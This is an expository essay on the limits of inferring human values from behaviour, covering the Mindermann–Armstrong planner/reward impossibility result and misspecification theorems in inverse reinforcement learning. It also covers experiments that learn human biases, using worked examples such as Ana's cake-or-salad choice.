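Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person by two components, a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* gives each action in each state a score between −1 and 1. The *planner* *p* turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's skill, bias and clumsiness. Applying the planner to the person's reward function gives their policy π, so *p(R)* = π. A state can again include the whole history so far.

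The learner knows the policy π and the environment completely, so it can already predict every action and would learn nothing from further observation. A pair (*p*, *R*) is *compatible* with π if *p(R)* = π, and the learner has to pick the right pair from all the compatible ones.

Their first theorem shows that, for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. It also shows that every planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. The first result holds because a planner can ignore its input and always output π. Complete knowledge of behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

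A learner that works with probabilities runs into the same difficulty. To judge how well a reward function explains the policy, it has to average over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

This cannot be calculated until somebody supplies *P(p)*, the probability of each planner. Mindermann and Armstrong compare this problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

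### Cake or salad

Suppose Ana always picks cake over salad at lunch. At least four explanations fit this behaviour. The last two columns of the table give the regret of an AI that orders for her, meaning the value it loses compared with ordering the better dish.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Planner | Regret if the AI orders cake | Regret if the AI orders salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
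| Rational cake-lover | 1 | −1 | Picks the higher reward | 0 | 2 |
| Anti-rational cake-hater | −1 | 1 | Picks the lower reward | 2 | 0 |
| Indifferent automaton | 0 | 0 | Picks cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Tempted salad-lover | −0.5 | 0.5 | Adds 1.5 to anything sweet, then picks the higher total | 1 | 0 |

With rewards between −1 and 1, the most an AI can lose on one lunch is 2, and either order risks losing that much. The AI can hedge by ordering cake with probability *q*. It then loses 2(1 − *q*) on average if Ana is the cake-lover and 2*q* if she is the cake-hater. The larger of these is smallest when *q* = 1/2, so the best hedge is to toss a coin, which makes the average loss 1, half the maximum, in both cases.

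The same holds for any environment. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, for a closely related problem, that whatever policy π′ an AI follows,

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi'',\,R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi'', R)$$

where Reg stands for regret. To see why, take the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, and then reverse its sign. The best and worst policies swap places. For any policy, the regret under the original function and the regret under the reversed one add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. Since every reward function is compatible with Ana's behaviour, watching her does nothing to lower this bound. It is a worst case, though, and an AI with good prior beliefs about human planners could do much better on average.

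Seeing more of Ana's behaviour would not settle what she wants, because every explanation can be extended to fit the new facts. Suppose that she orders salad whenever she has to choose a day ahead, and asks her colleagues to keep cake away from her desk. Most people would conclude that she is a tempted salad-lover. But the rational Ana could like ordering salad in advance and like eating cake when it is in front of her, the anti-rational Ana could have exactly the opposite tastes and always act against them, and the automaton could have a longer list of instructions. Even if everyone agrees that temptation is involved, somebody still has to decide whether Ana's advance orders or her choices when eating reflect what she wants.

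### Why Occam's razor does not help

Hardly anyone would take the cake-hater seriously, and the obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. This is also the standard way round theorems of this type, which generally hold only when all possibilities count equally. Mindermann and Armstrong measured the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. On the usual version of this prior, every extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability. They then looked for the simplest pairs compatible with a person's policy, and found three absurd ones among them:

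- the *indifferent* planner, which always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- the *greedy* planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else;
- the *anti-greedy* planner, which picks the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

For a single lunch, the greedy pair is equivalent to the rational cake-lover and seems sensible. In general, it is no better than the +1/−1 reward in the example where Ana carries her umbrella under a roof. An AI that maximised the greedy pair's reward function would copy her choices, including her mistakes. An AI with the all-zero reward function would have no reason to prefer any action, and one with the anti-greedy reward function would avoid whatever she would have done.

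The proof that these pairs are simple has two steps. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns any compatible pair into π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. And a short program can build each absurd pair out of π. If *K* is complexity and *c* covers the length of these instructions, then for any compatible pair (*p*, *R*) the indifferent pair satisfies

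$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

and the other two satisfy the same inequality.

Their other result about simplicity also applies to sensible explanations. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then does what *p* would do. If (*p*, *R*) is compatible with Ana's policy, so is (−*p*, −*R*), because the two reversals cancel. The reversals add only a few symbols to the program, so every account of what Ana wants has an almost equally simple counterpart in which she wants the exact opposite and fails every time. Nor is either sign convention simpler, since control engineers minimise costs while reinforcement learning researchers maximise rewards. An AI that mistook the reversed account for the true one would work as hard as it could against Ana.

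### What remains a conjecture

The proofs show that absurd pairs are among the simplest, but not that the reasonable pair, the one people would endorse as a fair account of someone's goals and failings, is more complex. Mindermann and Armstrong argue informally that it is, and label the claim a conjecture. Proving it would require a formal definition of "reasonable", and anyone who had one would already be close to solving the whole problem.

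Their main argument is that a reasonable pair must contain a great deal of detail about bias. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A reasonable planner must include the strength of this effect for each person and product, including that it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd pairs contain none of this detail. Judgements about rationality also vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one reasonable pair therefore takes information about who is judging, and perhaps about which argument they last heard. Finally, people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple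 rule for inferring goals from behaviour.

All this makes it plausible that a reasonable pair is complex, but it has to be compared with the policy, which is extremely complex too. The brain may produce behaviour by combining something like goals with something like a planner, in which case the shortest program for Ana's policy might contain both. The indifferent pair would then have to compute her policy from her real goals and add a wrapper, which would make it slightly *longer* than the reasonable pair. A defender of the conjecture can reply that a reasonable pair also determines how far each of Ana's choices falls short of her goals, and that nobody knows a simple way to get this from the policy. This is only weak evidence for the conjecture, since nobody knows a short program for the policy either.

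The conjecture is therefore open, but it matters less than it seems. Even if it is false, the reasonable pair is only a few symbols shorter than its rivals, and its negative is only slightly longer than it is. Being ten bits shorter would make the reasonable pair about a thousand times as probable as a rival, but the rival might be ten bits shorter in a different programming language.

### Other languages and other kinds of simplicity

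One can also object that the theorems depend on the choice of language. In a language where the single symbol "0" stands for Ana's true planner and reward function, the true pair is the simplest of all. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as you like, so they restrict their results to languages that can briefly express operations such as "pick the highest" and "reverse the sign". This restriction seems fair, because somebody would have to know the true pair already to design a language that favours it, and the language would then be supplying information that the data couldn't.

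A more promising idea is to count running time as well as length. The greedy pair is wasteful, because it runs Ana's whole policy once for every action it considers. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* covers two such measures. One adds the program's running time to its length, and the other adds the logarithm of the running time. The indifferent pair does as well as before, since it runs no slower than the policy. To show the same for the other two pairs, the appendix assumes that a planner can read the reward function's source code. The planner can then detect that the code is just a wrapper around the policy, and run the policy once. The proof is only a sketch, and without the assumption a time limit might exclude those two pairs.

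The appendix also considers restricting how complexity is divided between the planner and the reward function. Restricting only one of them does not help, because each absurd pair has one trivial component. Requiring both to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd pairs, but it would still allow mixtures, such as one in which Ana is an automaton in half of all situations and greedy in the other half.

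A learner could instead combine simplicity with competence, and look for a short reward function that the person is unusually good at satisfying. Suppose Ana chooses between two dishes at 20 lunches and takes the sweeter one every time. Of the million or so possible policies, only hers obtains that much sweetness, which would be a remarkable coincidence if she were indifferent to it. If she hated sweet things, every possible policy would do at least as well as hers. This criterion rules out the automaton and the cake-hater, but also the tempted salad-lover, who fails as consistently as the cake-hater. Assuming competence is reasonable for much of what people do, but it leads the learner to interpret any systematic mistake as a goal.

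### How people manage it

People often agree when they infer each other's goals, which is compatible with Mindermann and Armstrong's argument. Their theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, so they conclude that people who agree must share beliefs that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*. Such assumptions cover which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Examples include "people do not usually hate everything they choose" and "a choice made calmly in advance counts for more than one made in front of the cake".

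This reading seems right, and it makes the result less bleak than the paper's title suggests. The theorems prove that a machine needs something besides behaviour and a preference for simplicity to learn human values, not that it can't learn them. It may still need a lot. Recognising that a friend is tempted feels effortless, but so does recognising a face, which programmers found very hard to write down as rules. People also agree most in familiar cases, whereas ambitious value learning needs assumptions that hold everywhere.

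*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay on the same result, explains why scientists can work with rival theories that fit the same data but value learners can't. If two theories of gravity will always make identical predictions, an engineer can use either, whichever is true. The cake-lover and cake-hater theories of Ana also make identical predictions, but an AI trying to help her has to order one dish or the other.

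Mindermann and Armstrong's appendices use a poker hand to show how much we can take for granted when we judge what someone wants from what they do. Alice has a full house, and only four tens would beat her. Her opponent Bob is unlikely to have them, but he is betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want his money and believe, given the odds, that he doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, given his confidence, that he does. These two reward functions are exact opposites, yet each makes calling rational when combined with the corresponding belief. An observer could try to tell them apart by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, but would still be assuming that she then acts to get what she wants. The steps of her reasoning might also settle the question, but they happen inside her head and are not part of her behaviour.

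Another way to supply the missing assumption is to train the learner on examples of behaviour labelled with the true rewards behind them, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) did this in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They proved that, under standard assumptions and with enough data, the method infers rewards as well as the behaviour allows, even from terrible demonstrations or from gestures. This result requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the examples. Labelled examples are easy to produce in simulated robot tasks, where the experimenter sets the goal, but nobody has the right labels for a person's life goals. If Ana wrote them herself, the learner would have to assume that she knows what she wants and reports it correctly.

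### How much each assumption buys

Several results from 2025 and 2026 make the original theorem more precise, by working out what an observer can and can't infer under particular assumptions. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studied the comparisons that companies use to train language models, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. In Xing's model, three things determine the choice:

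$$\text{log-odds of choosing } A \text{ over } B = \eta + \beta\,(R_A - R_B)$$

Here β measures how much attention the person pays to the difference in reward, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for longer answers. If people choose A 60% of the time, the log-odds are about 0.41. That fits a small advantage for A with full attention, but it also fits B being better by a whole point if a default tendency of 1.41 towards A outweighs the difference. Xing proved that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of default tendencies reproduces the data exactly, however much data there is. If the observer can assume there are no default tendencies, the majority choice reveals which answer is better, but not by how much. A 50–50 split is especially hard to interpret, because the answers may be equally good or one may contain a serious flaw that hardly anyone noticed.

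*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what works, such as a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. It first assumes only that the person's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn what the best action is by guessing that the person values whatever they did last, which amounts to imitating them one step late. The observer can't learn how much better the best action is than the others, because any method of estimating the rewards will, for some such learner, have a total error that keeps growing in proportion to time. If we also assume that the person settles into Boltzmann-rational choices, the frequencies of different actions reveal the sizes of the rewards too, up to an arbitrary constant. But this extra knowledge is only as reliable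 as the assumption about how people err.

Not knowing an agent's beliefs can be as much of an obstacle as not knowing its biases. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assumed an AI that acts optimally by its own model of the world and whose utility the observer knows. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the observer wants to predict its choice for patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at a certain level. Under one model of the world that fits every observation, the first treatment works for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. Under another that fits equally well, the figures are 80% and 40%. The observer can't tell which model the AI uses, so can't predict which treatment it will choose. Christiano's lookup table would solve this particular problem, since it would include these patients.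 A real learner has no such table, and would be uncertain about beliefs as well as goals.

All these results assume that the person has a reward function. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) uses Occam's razor to argue against this assumption. It proposes that people act by completing patterns from their memories, their social setting and their sense of who they are, and that behaving rationally is one of the norms they pick up. Preferences result from this process rather than causing it. The paper claims to explain, with fewer assumptions, everything that reward-based theories explain. If so, the simplest account of Ana's behaviour contains no reward function, and a value learner has to supply one itself. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) uses mathematics to reach a compatible view, that treating a system as an agent with goals is optional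 and can generally be done in many ways.

### Behaviour under manipulation

A complete table also includes what Ana would do if somebody drugged her or lied to her. Suppose a drug would make her crave tap water and choose it over everything else. Perhaps her reward function depends on whether she has taken the drug, and she is as rational as ever. Or perhaps her reward function is unchanged and the drug stops her from acting on it. Mindermann and Armstrong show that both accounts fit the behaviour. They also show that an AI that gives the first account a very low probability may still decide to drug her, if the new craving is easy enough to satisfy and drugging her does little harm by her old values.

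Ruling out the first account would not protect Ana. If she is a tempted salad-lover, an AI that took control of her choices and made her eat salad would raise her reward from −0.5 to 0.5 at every lunch. Under the inferred reward function this is a clear improvement, because that function covers only food and leaves out Ana's wish to run her own life. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture ideas like mental integrity and self-determination. Someone would have to add those as normative assumptions too.

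## How accurate must a model of human error be, and can one be learned?

The most direct way to supply the missing assumptions is to write down a mistake model and use it to infer what people want, accepting that the model will be somewhat wrong. This is reasonable to try, since engineers often work with slightly wrong models. It works if a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred values. Statisticians call a mismatch between the assumed model and the process that produced the data *misspecification*.

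The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans collected examples of how wrong assumptions about people mislead inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a model that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. To a model that leaves out forgetting, someone who keeps forgetting a password seems to enjoy resetting it. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, the algorithm needs a rule for whether a reflex counts as an action that reveals the pilot's values. More data of the same kind won't necessarily correct these errors, because the algorithm's predictions can be checked only against people's actions, not their values.

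### Alice and the deadline

In Steinhardt and Evans's main example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works or relaxes. She loses 1 point for doing the work and gains a reward *R* for finishing the task, and the observer wants to estimate *R*. Finishing later is very slightly worse than finishing earlier, so a perfectly rational Alice would do the task on the first day or never. But Alice relaxes for eight days and does it on the ninth.

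Steinhardt and Evans ran two IRL models on this record. The "optimal" model assumes, like most IRL, that Alice is rational apart from some unknown amount of random noise. After six days it assigns very high probability to *R* being too small to justify the work, which would mean that Alice doesn't care about the paper. An assistant that acted on that estimate might have deleted her notes. When she finishes on the ninth day, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it started, because the model can fit the whole sequence only if Alice acts largely at random. It has learned almost nothing about *R* from nine days of observation.

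The "possibly discounting" model also allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward *d* days away is worth only 1/(1 + *kd*) of its immediate value, where *k* measures the person's impatience. A hyperbolic discounter may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, and yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. To see how this explains Alice, suppose that *k* = 1, that the finished paper is worth 2.5 points, and that the reward arrives the day after she does the work. Then

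$$\text{work today: } -1 + \tfrac{2.5}{2} = 0.25 \qquad \text{work tomorrow: } -\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2.5}{3} \approx 0.33$$

so Alice decides to work tomorrow. The next day she does the same sum and gets the same answer. On the ninth day the only alternative is not to do the task at all, which is worth 0, so she works. The possibly discounting model never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care. It owes this success to Steinhardt and Evans, who guessed the right bias and put it in.

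Long-term plans make the problem worse. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99% of the days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day. But if a small error about the plan makes it wrong on two days, it is less accurate than the model with the wrong values, and an algorithm that selects the better predictor will select those wrong values.

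Real behaviour may contain more clues than this. A student who wants to pass an exam practises old papers and skips topics that won't come up, and a model that includes the exam would predict those details better. Steinhardt and Evans consider this argument reasonable, but note that people made a similar one about language. Linguistic theory implies that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that used tree structures predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a plain sequence. These clues may also be missing from the data. Internet companies have many short records of different people but few long records of one person, and even a long record may show a student reading course notes every evening but not sitting the exam. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward function, such as what the person does on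 day 100, but choosing those predictions already requires some idea of what the person wants.

### Which errors a mistake model can survive

These cases prove that misspecification can do harm, but some of it may be harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the most common mistake models tolerate. In their framework, a person has a true reward function *R*\* and turns it into a policy by some real process *g*. The learner assumes a different process *f*. After observing the whole policy, it settles on a reward function *R*ₕ that would explain it:

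$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

The model *f* is *robust* to *g* if every such *R*ₕ is equivalent to *R*\*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. One requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies, which is enough for an AI that can find the best policy. The other requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters for an AI that can find only a good policy, not the best one.

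A learner that assumes people are optimal can't tolerate any misspecification, even if the learned reward function only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The learner takes the actions it observes in each state to be exactly the best ones, so if the real process ever produces a different set of actions, the learned reward function has the wrong optimal policies.

Boltzmann rationality is much more robust by that standard. It is robust to another process if and only if that process gives every action some chance of being chosen and makes the best actions the most likely. The exact probabilities don't matter. Suppose Ana makes the right decision about her umbrella on 90% of mornings, however much is at stake. A Boltzmann-rational person would make fewer mistakes when the stakes were higher, so the model is wrong about her. A learner using the model will still infer that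 she should take the umbrella on grey mornings. But if she underestimates the chance of rain and leaves the umbrella at home on most grey mornings, the learner will wrongly infer that leaving it is best.

This makes the result less useful for ambitious value learning than it looks. The condition requires people to take the right action more often than any other in every state. An AI that maximises the learned function in the same environment will do whatever the person does most often, so it will avoid their occasional slips but repeat their bad habits.

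If the learned function also has to rank all policies correctly, the only harmless error in the Boltzmann rationality model is a wrong value of β, which measures how reliably people choose. A wrong β changes the scale of the inferred rewards but not the ranking. A third common model, *maximum causal entropy*, assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. By the ranking standard, its only harmless error is a wrong bonus size. Skalse and Abate place its overall robustness between that of the other two models.

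### Wrong discount rates and wrong odds

None of the three models tolerates an error about how much people discount the future. Skalse and Abate found this surprising, since researchers usually choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily.

Suppose Ana can take a holiday now that is worth 10 points to her, or one next year that is worth 15. Her discount rate is 0.5, which halves the value of a reward for each year of delay, so the later holiday is worth 7.5 points today. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she chooses the earlier one about 92% of the time. An analyst knows β and the value of the earlier holiday, but assumes a discount rate of 0.9. From her choices, the analyst correctly infers that the later holiday is worth 7.5 points today, but concludes that it will be worth 7.5/0.9, or about 8.3 points, when she takes it. The analyst has mistaken Ana's impatience for a weaker preference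 for the later holiday itself. If an AI then uses these inferred rewards to plan for her with a rate of 0.9, perhaps because she asked for help being more patient, it will still book the earlier holiday. With her true rewards, it would have booked the later one, which is worth 13.5 points today at that rate.

This example still gives a roughly sensible answer, but others can be much worse because of *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each state, and change the reward for going from state *s* to state *s′* as follows, where γ is the discount rate:

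$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The new terms add γΦ(*s′*) to the agent's reward when it enters state *s′* and subtract Φ(*s′*) one step later, when it leaves. Discounted back to the moment of entry, the subtraction is worth −γΦ(*s′*), so the two amounts cancel. The totals for all policies therefore change by the same constant, and nobody watching the agent can tell whether its reward function contains these terms.

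The loans cancel only at the right discount rate. Suppose Φ is 1,000 for one state and 0 elsewhere. At a rate of 0.9, the agent receives 900 points and makes a repayment that is also worth 900. At a rate of 0.89, the agent still receives 900 points but the repayment is worth 890, so going through that state seems 10 points better than it should. If Φ is a hundred times larger, the distortion is 1,000 points. Unless the two rates are equal, a large enough loan will outweigh everything else in the reward function.

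Errors about how actions lead to outcomes, which Skalse and Abate call errors in the *transition function*, cause similar trouble. Going without an umbrella on a grey morning gives Ana an average reward of −3, because the chance of rain is 30%. Suppose the learner assumes it is 60%. It must then find rewards for rain and for staying dry that average −3 at those odds. Rewards of −5 for rain and 0 for staying dry would fit and do no harm. But −15 and +15 would fit equally well, and at the real odds they average +6. An AI that combined the second pair with an accurate weather forecast would leave the umbrella at home every grey morning.

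Adding more psychology to the mistake model doesn't necessarily solve this. Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong discount rate causes any model to fail if its predictions are unaffected by potential shaping and actions have some influence on what happens next. A wrong transition function does the same to any model whose predictions depend only on the average reward of each action. They expect most natural models to have both properties. They leave open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting, the bias that explained Alice's behavior.

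### How large the errors can be

The 2023 theorems count two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so they do not distinguish a trivial error from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would at least lead to a similar reward function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) tests this with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. When an AI improves its policy according to one function, a small distance limits how much it can lose according to the other. That loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance.

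A wrong β is still harmless. But if the discount rate or the transition function is even slightly wrong, these models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, so in the worst case the learned function may be no better than an unrelated one.

Another theorem covers small errors in the observed policy, which are unavoidable when the observer has only a sample of someone's choices. It shows that a tiny error can reverse the learned ranking under any mistake model in which a small change in rewards causes a small change in behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality. Suppose Ana picks cake over salad 51% of the time, but only 49% of the time in the observer's sample. The observer then concludes that she prefers salad. With β = 1, the two dishes differ by only 0.04 points, so this mistake hardly matters. Skalse and Abate agree that such cases are not too worrying by themselves, but excluding small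 reward functions doesn't solve the problem. A reward function can contain very large numbers that cancel, like the loans above, leaving only tiny differences between policies. A nearly even split may also come from someone who has a great deal at stake and chooses erratically, and then getting the preference backwards matters a lot.

These are all worst-case results that depend on letting the reward function be almost anything. For example, if the learner knows that Ana gets 0 points for simply staying dry, the absurd solution to the umbrella problem disappears. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the reward functions in this way, or asking only for a guarantee that holds with high probability, but the true reward function must then be one of those the learner allows. Their theorems don't show how often IRL goes badly wrong in practice. They do show that a nearly correct mistake model need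 not lead to nearly correct values, so we need a good reason to trust a learned function before an AI maximises it everywhere. Even a nearly correct model is hard to get, since published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

More accurate models are still worth having. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human error led to large errors in the inferred rewards, which better models reduced. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever remove misspecification completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains, because a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

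### Inferring biases and preferences together

An algorithm can consider several biases and infer which ones a person has, instead of assuming a particular one. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They distinguish *naive* discounters, who expect their future selves to share their present priorities, from *sophisticated* ones, who know that they will be tempted. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of discounter, and updates these probabilities using the person's actions.

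In one example, a hungry person walks through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. She takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and eats there instead. If she had only wanted a doughnut, she would probably have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started. The algorithm infers that she either acts very randomly or is a naive discounter who likes the café somewhat more than the doughnut shop, enough to set out for it but not enough to walk past the doughnuts. Another walker reaches the café by a long detour that avoids the doughnut shop, as a sophisticated discounter would. But if the noodle shop is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

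Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm's conclusions with those of human judges. In one experiment, the judges saw somebody eat at the doughnut shop twice and take the long detour to the café once. A model without temptation infers that this person prefers doughnuts. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 judges thought so too. This result is weak because the judges' margin of error was 7 points, so an even split was within it. Another experiment supported temptation more clearly. In it, 120 people knew that the walker was familiar with the area and had gone straight to the café twice before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of what she did next.

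This method avoids the impossibility result by excluding absurd planners, such as a person who tries to get what they like least. It also assumes that people's preferences before discounting are what they really want, so the wish for an immediate doughnut counts as a temptation, not a value. Most people would probably agree in this case, but agreement with human judges was the only test Evans and colleagues had, and they name finding another standard as a priority for future work. If a person has a bias that the method doesn't include, the algorithm must treat the effects of that bias as preferences, false beliefs or noise.

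### Learning the planner from examples

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, but a neural network might be able to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). The impossibility result would apply to a network that could learn any planner, so they made some assumptions. Both of their algorithms assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks.

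Algorithm 1 also assumes that the observer knows the person's true rewards in some of the tasks. It trains the network to predict what the person does in those tasks, then uses the trained network as the planner and searches for the rewards that best explain what the person does in the other tasks. Algorithm 2 doesn't require any known rewards, but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent and uses the trained network to make an initial guess at the rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

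Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some people were optimal, while others were naive or sophisticated discounters, were too short-sighted to notice distant rewards, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each of these six types also had a noisy, Boltzmann-rational version. Each algorithm had 8,000 demonstrations, and Algorithm 1 also had the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table gives the percentage of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by maximising the inferred rewards. For comparison, it includes networks trained to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent and never adjusted to the person, and an exact optimal planner that doesn't use a neural network.

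| Simulated person | Network that assumes optimality | Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Exact optimal planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Naive discounter with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
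| Overconfident with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But the advantage is smaller than it looks from the averages, because each fixed assumption does badly on half of the people. Suppose an observer knew only whether each person was noisy, and assumed Boltzmann rationality for the noisy people and optimality for the others. That observer would score about 86% on average, roughly the same as Algorithm 2. Algorithm 1 did better, mainly with noisy discounters.

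Using a neural network also reduced the reward obtained. For an optimal person, the exact planner obtained 98% of the maximum reward, about ten percentage points more than either learning algorithm. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases, and that progress would require better neural planners. Their conclusion holds for people who make no random errors. For some of the people who do, the exact planner scored below 10% because its assumption that they were optimal was so inaccurate.

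They also ran Algorithm 2 without its initial training on an optimal agent. Planning with the rewards this version inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet when the walls of the grid moved, it correctly predicted 72% of the optimal person's actions, compared with 64% for the full algorithm. The version that predicted behavior better had inferred much worse values, which is the problem Steinhardt and Evans worried about. The result also suggests that most of Algorithm 2's success came from assuming that people are nearly optimal, and much less from what it learned about their biases.

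That assumption is plausible for walking across a grid but much less so for choosing a career or governing a country. Algorithm 1 doesn't need it, but like other methods that learn from labelled examples, it needs somebody who knows the person's true rewards. The assumption that people plan the same way in different tasks is also strong, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because people may use different rules of thumb in different domains. For example, somebody who is overconfident about finishing papers may be realistic about the weather.

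### People who are still learning

The methods so far treat a person's policy as fixed, but people also make mistakes because they haven't yet learned what works. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that what an observer can infer from such a person depends on how the person learns and on what the observer wants to know. In this table, "possible" means the observer's average error shrinks towards zero over time.

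| What the observer tries to infer | If the person's average regret shrinks to zero | If the person settles into Boltzmann-rational choices |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Open |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational person with the same rewards would take each action | Impossible | Open |
| The rewards themselves, up to a constant | Impossible | Possible |

The impossibility proof uses a person who always takes the same action. This behaviour is perfect whether that action is the only one worth anything or all actions are equally good. The observer sees the same thing in both cases, so any guess about the rewards will be wrong by a fixed amount at every step in at least one of them. Someone who never makes a mistake gives no information about how bad the alternatives are.

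A Boltzmann-rational person does give this information through how often they make mistakes. If the person's total error grows with the square root of time, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster.

In the simplest setting, where the same choice comes up repeatedly, an observer who knows the rewards also knows the best action, since small errors in the estimated rewards can cause only small losses. The two entries are still open because it isn't known whether the observer can achieve a stronger bound that Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture. Their proven bound becomes very loose if the person rarely takes some of the actions, and it doesn't apply until the person has tried every action at least once. This is a serious limitation for ambitious value learning, because people have hardly ever taken many of the actions that would matter most.

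These guarantees avoid the impossibility result by assuming that people learn successfully, meaning that either their average regret approaches zero or their estimates of the rewards converge to the truth. Neither assumption holds for Ana if she keeps underestimating the chance of rain all her life.

### Limiting the cost of mistakes without explaining them

An observer could also limit how much worse people's mistakes make their results, without assuming anything about how they go wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) developed a method of this kind for data from several imperfect people. Someone sets a limit on how far each person might fall short of the best policy. The algorithm then keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit.

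Suppose the rewards for cake and salad can't be negative and must add up to 1. Ana always picks cake, and the declared limit on her loss is 0.2. Salad can then be at most 0.2 points better than cake, so the reward for cake is at least 0.4. This rules out that she hates cake, but she may still slightly prefer salad. Now suppose Ben always picks salad and has a limit of 0.1. Cake can then be at most 0.1 points better than salad, so its reward is at most 0.55. Together, the two records put the reward for cake between 0.4 and 0.55.

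Kim and colleagues proved that adding people never enlarges the set of remaining reward functions. If the people vary enough in the right ways, the set can shrink until every reward function in it makes the ideal policy optimal or nearly optimal, even if none of the people comes close to that policy. Imitation could not achieve this, and the method doesn't require a model of anyone's biases.

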